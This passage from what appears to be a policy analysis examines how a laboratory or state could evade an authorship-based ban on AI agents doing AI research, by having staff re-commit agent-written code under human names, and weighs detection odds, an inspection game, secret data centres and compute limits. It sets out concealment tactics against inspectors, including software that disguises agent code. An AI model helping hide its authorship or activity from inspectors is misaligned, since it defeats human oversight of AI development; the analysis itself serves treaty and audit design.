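The conclusion is modest, because "part" of the advantage could mean a tenth or nine-tenths. How much of the advantage the laboratory keeps depends mainly on whether the costs grow with the amount of agent work.

### How far the premises hold

The value of evasion depends on how much agents speed up research, which is still disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that experts at a workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

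METR (2026) looked for evidence in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. AI agents shared credit with humans for four records, and the ideas in those four were about as deep as those in other recent records. Newer agents can find improvements without help. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest focused on the optimizer, the part of the training code that adjusts a model's weights. By the company's scoring, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap the company measured.

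Evasion also gains a laboratory only the benefit that forbidden tools add beyond permitted ones. If an agreement allows autocompletion and lets agents answer questions, a laboratory that complies with it already gets some of the benefit of AI assistance.

How much effort re-committing takes depends on what inspectors check. A laboratory has to spend time teaching Maria Okafor the agent's method only if inspectors might question her about it, and it has to limit its output only if they know what normal output looks like. If they conduct no interviews and have no baseline, the laboratory only has to copy the finished code into a new branch, which takes almost no effort.

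The weakest claim is that both burdens grow with the amount of agent work. Labour grows with the amount of code people commit, and most of what an agent does never needs committing. In the earlier example, the agent tried sixty variants of a training method and Okafor committed one. Retyping it would take her about 46 minutes whether the agent had tried sixty variants or six thousand. The limit on output has no effect until the laboratory reaches it. A laboratory that re-commits only its few best results could therefore avoid most of the burden.

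### A few short changes

How much such a laboratory would gain depends on whether a few small changes account for most of the value. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result and so could be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once for a brief test.

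These figures cover published successes and leave out failed experiments, so the research used more computing than they show. But researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully.

Some of the innovations take very little code, though Barnett did not count lines. One is AdamW, a standard optimizer whose main new idea was to shrink each weight slightly at every step, separately from the correction for the model's errors. The experiments in the AdamW paper took about 1.76 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Eight H100s could do that in under 40 minutes at full rated speed, or in about an hour and a half at a more realistic 40%.

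The idea takes up two lines in a program printed by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. The whole program, an optimizer called Lion that a computer search discovered, is eight lines long. It can be even shorter:

```python
def lion_step(w, grad, m, lr, decay):
    step = sign(0.9 * m + 0.1 * grad)
    m = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * grad
    w = w - lr * (step + decay * w)
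    return w, m
```

Here `w` is a weight, `grad` shows how changing it would affect the error, and `m` is a running average of earlier values of `grad`. The `sign` function keeps only the direction of the adjustment, and `decay * w` comes from AdamW. Chen and colleagues report that Lion cut the computing needed to pretrain an image model to as little as a fifth, although it was not significantly better than AdamW on some large language and image-text datasets.

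Okafor could type this in a couple of minutes and explain it after studying it for an afternoon. It is too short for an inspector to compare with her usual style. A match with an agent's output would also be weak evidence, because different searches can reach the same idea. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another search that arrived at a similar `sign` step, apparently independently.

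Searching for even a short program can leave many entries in the job logs. Chen and colleagues' search took about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU v2, an older Google chip, and each run evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 candidate programs. At the chips' rated speeds, this is roughly 3,300 hours on one H100. An inspector with the logs could ask why Okafor needed thousands of trials to write five lines. But the sixty trials in the earlier example took 4,800 chip-hours, or 0.8% of a large laboratory's capacity over a weekend, so an inspector without reliable logs could easily miss a search of this size.

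A method that works in a small test may also fail in a large one. The models Chen and colleagues ultimately cared about could need more than 10,000 times as much training as their test tasks. In some searches, the programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Scher notes that practitioners see many ideas fail this way. A laboratory would therefore need larger trials, probably on monitored chips, to learn which of its short changes were worth using.

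The speedrun gives some evidence that value is spread across many changes. Its 77 records produced a speed-up by a factor of 31, so each was on average about 4.6% faster than the one before. Ten average records would give a factor of only 1.6. METR also found that changes it classed as shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21. But a laboratory would choose better-than-average changes, and one record that mostly involved adopting a new software library gave a 30% speed-up. The contest model is also very small, so frontier research may be different.

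### How exposure grows with volume

Each re-committed change gives inspectors another chance to discover the evasion. If every change has a probability *p* of exposing the laboratory, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* changes does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each change carries a 1% risk, the total risk is about 10% for 10 changes and 63% for 100. The table compares this risk with the share of value that a laboratory would get by re-committing only the best changes out of 100 available. In the last column, the second-best change is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on.

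| Changes re-committed | Chance of exposure | Share of value if all are equal | Share of value if it falls with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| 20 | 18% | 20% | 69% |
| 50 | 39% | 50% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

When the changes differ in value, the best ten bring more than half the benefit with about a 10% chance of exposure, compared with 63% for all 100. A laboratory that can pick its best ideas in advance has good reason to stop there. Otherwise, it will either re-commit more changes or miss some of the valuable ones.

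The 63% is unreliable, though, because the risks are probably correlated. Each change involves the same engineers, tools and logs, so inspectors who miss the first change may miss the rest for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inspectors have a method that catches each change with a probability of 10%, and a 90% chance that they have no working method. The average risk per change is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is 6.5% for 10 changes and only 10% for 100, because inspectors without a working method don't catch any changes.

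Correlation also makes a discovery more damaging. An inspector who finds one falsely attributed change will examine everything else committed under the same name, and may find the other 99 changes within days. The risk per change may also rise with volume, as more people learn about the arrangement and the laboratory's output becomes harder to believe. Assuming independence could therefore overstate or understate the risk of 100 changes.

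### If software does the disguising

The evasion could take less labour if software made agent code look human. It would then provide almost the full benefit under the earlier speed formula, and only the limit on output would remain.

However, software can't make Okafor remember research she didn't do. She would still have to study the method before an interview, and colleagues who sat beside her would still know what she had been working on. A program built to disguise code is also evidence. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's undercover mode, and a laboratory under inspection could similarly expose a tool with a much worse purpose. Automation therefore weakens the argument most where inspectors look only at the repository.

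### If agents supply only the ideas

People might write all the code themselves and use agents only to decide what to write. Station, an agent in the speedrun, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting called `window_size`, a bug that people had missed for months. An agent could report this in one sentence, and Okafor could then fix the bug herself. Her commit would look entirely human because she had written the code.

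METR could not tell how far people had directed the agents in the speedrun, even though the records openly credited the agents. METR also attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries. An agent that tells Okafor which published idea to try plays a role very similar to that of a well-read colleague.

The laboratory would lose the agents' speed at coding. Suppose a 100-day project is half coding and half other research, and agents halve the time for the other research. The project then takes 75 days, which is 1.33 times as fast, compared with 1.82 times in the earlier example where agents did the coding. The laboratory gets this smaller gain without disguising any code.

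The argument from cost doesn't adequately address this problem. A restriction based on authorship depends on how somebody produced the work, which the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose can ignore. The restriction could forbid agents to propose experiments, but inspectors would have to enforce that rule from records of the agents' conversations, since the code wouldn't show whether an agent had proposed the experiment.

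### A modest lead in a race

Even if re-committing speeds up a laboratory's work only slightly, that could matter to a state close behind a rival. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues estimate that American AI is about four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI. Their report was published by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In the table, the evader starts six months behind a rival that complies, and progress depends only on research speed.

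| Evader's research speed | Source of the figure | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | Agents with no added labour | 7 |
| 1.54 | After the labour of re-committing | 11 |
| 1.25 | At the limit on believable output | 24 |

The overhead of the evasion more than triples the time needed to catch up, which gives inspectors more time to discover it. But the evader can still catch up eventually, and a state might accept a two-year wait.

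Research speed is only one part of a race. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if two laboratories benefit equally from the same method, a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold. To close the gap, an evader with fewer chips would need to keep its methods secret or find ones that helped it more than they helped its rival. The comparison also assumes that the leader's methods don't leak. According to the AI Futures Project, a lot of Chinese progress comes from copying the behaviour of American models and using American algorithms, so slower American research would probably slow Chinese progress too.

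### A simple inspection game

Whether a laboratory evades the restriction also depends on the penalty if inspectors catch it. A simple game shows how the gain, the risk and the penalty together affect the laboratory's decision. Each quarter, the laboratory decides whether to re-commit agent code, and the inspectors decide whether to inspect thoroughly. Neither knows the other's choice.

The laboratory gains *G* if it evades the restriction undetected, and loses *P* if the inspectors catch it. An inspection detects evasion with probability *d*, and the inspectors inspect in a share *q* of quarters. Evasion pays on average if

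(1 − qd) × G > qd × P

which is the same as qd < G / (G + P).

If *G* = 10, *P* = 40 and *d* = 50% (all invented values), evasion stops being worthwhile when the overall chance of detection reaches 10 / 50, or 20%. Since an inspection succeeds only half the time, the inspectors need to inspect in 40% of quarters.

The inspectors have costs too. If an inspection costs them 1 and undetected evasion costs them 20, inspecting is worthwhile only when the laboratory evades the restriction in at least 10% of quarters, because 10% × 50% × 20 = 1. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the inspectors therefore inspect in 40% of quarters and the laboratory evades the restriction in 10%. If the inspectors can credibly commit to inspecting in slightly more than 40% of quarters, the laboratory does best by always complying.

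Re-committing takes labour and limits output, and both reduce *G*. In the earlier speed example, the labour removed about a third of the gain, and the limit on output left about three-tenths of it.

| Case | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed | Quarters with an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion has no cost | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Labour removes a third of the gain | 6.7 | 40 | 14% | 29% |
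| The output limit leaves three-tenths | 3 | 40 | 7% | 14% |

The cost therefore lets inspectors deter the laboratory with fewer inspections, even when it doesn't stop evasion by itself. It helps much less if the laboratory re-commits only a few valuable changes, because the laboratory may then keep most of its gain.

The game also assumes that a laboratory loses its gain when inspectors catch it. But research is hard to take back, since Okafor and her colleagues will still know the method. If the laboratory keeps the gain and also pays the penalty, the chance of detection has to reach 10 / 40, or 25%, to deter it, so inspections are needed in half of all quarters.

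### Why a state is harder to deter

A company's managers risk prison, and a fine or a ban on training could cost the company more than it gained from the evasion. Scher gives the risk of being caught and punished as one reason people and companies usually obey the law.

Nobody can imprison a state. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. But a large state may be able to bear the sanctions, and trying to disrupt its project could start a wider conflict. The state may also value the gain more if it believes its security is at stake. With a gain of 30 and a penalty of 20, the chance of detection would have to reach 60% to deter it. Inspections that succeed half the time could not deter such a state even if they were quarterly.

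Other states may also hesitate to accuse a state that evades the restrictions. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on data about 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They note that states have historically not requested challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to check a suspected violation, when the violator had a great power as its patron. The United States and China are great powers themselves, so they would not need a patron. The paper suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the first accusation.

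A single commit with a false author would be poor grounds for a confrontation between great powers, and unusual computing activity would not by itself show who wrote the code. A state may face a smaller penalty than the agreement specifies, because nobody wants to impose the full penalty on such ambiguous evidence.

### Re-committing and secret data centres

A state willing to violate an agreement has other options. Scher calls secret data centres "the most difficult challenge", because a state could use them to run agents and test the agents' ideas. A secret project currently needs experts as well as computing, but it will need only computing once AI systems can do the research themselves.

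A site for small experiments could be very small. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around that size in the world. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow twice that capacity outside monitored facilities (up to 16 H100s or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025), so a state might not even have to break the rules on chips.

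| Approach | Computing needed | Main limit | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-committing at a declared laboratory | Part of the declared chips | People's time and believable output | Logs, interviews and informants |
| Small secret site | Perhaps 8 to 16 H100s | No large-scale tests or training | Intelligence gathering and informants |
| Large secret site | Thousands of chips | Money, electricity and chip supply | The same, plus chip tracking and power use |
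| Small secret site, then re-committing | As for the small site | Believable output at the declared laboratory | Informants, interviews and missing experiments |

A state that could build a large site undetected would have little reason to re-commit agent-written code under human names, because it could do the research and train the final model there without showing anyone the code.

A small site is different, because its discoveries are most useful on large clusters, and inspectors will probably be monitoring those. If they review the code for a large training run and find a new method, Okafor's name on the commit gives them an explanation of where it came from. Re-committing may therefore be most valuable for bringing a few results from a secret site into a declared laboratory, and disguising so few takes little work.

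Small sites may become less useful over time. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible number. If the trends continued, developing the median innovation in 2028 would use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would look for ideas that need less computing power, and agents might be good at finding them.

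### Rules on compute and agent use

Restrictions on computing avoid much of this problem because a chip does the same work whoever's name is on the code. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. They would publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be using its own computing to help its competitors. At most 5% would remain for secret work on AI capabilities.

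In a laboratory with 10,000 chips, this leaves 500 chips for capabilities, or 30,000 chip-hours over a 60-hour weekend. The agent's sixty trials would use 16% of those chip-hours, compared with 0.8% of the laboratory's total for the weekend.

False authorship could still help conceal a breach of the computing rules. If the laboratory recorded an agent's research as customer use, for example, it would need another explanation for the code the agent produced, and committing that code under a human's name could provide one. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check that computing assigned to customers serves them. It considers embedded auditors and government enforcement sufficient within one country, but wants stronger hardware-based checks between states, partly because a state might have "dark compute" outside the agreement.

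Limits on computing also leave room for a lot of research. One of Barnett's examples, a cap of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a month, would allow researchers to run the AdamW experiments 56 times a month. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so a government may still want a separate restriction on agents.

As an alternative to the computing minimums, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies doing AI research use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would reduce the gain from evasion, since an honest laboratory could still use fairly capable agents. But a laboratory could still benefit from false authorship by attributing a newer model's work to a person or an older model. Auditors would have to examine what each model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The most extreme version,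 a complete ban on AI assistance, would amount to an authorship-based restriction if auditors relied on the repository to enforce it.

A proposal by IFP, an American think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed one to move computing and staff to other work. If a threshold depended on the share of research that agents did, and auditors measured that share from commits, a company could stay below it by putting people's names on agents' code. Measuring the agents' computing and activity instead would remove that incentive, provided the auditors could see all the chips the agents ran on.
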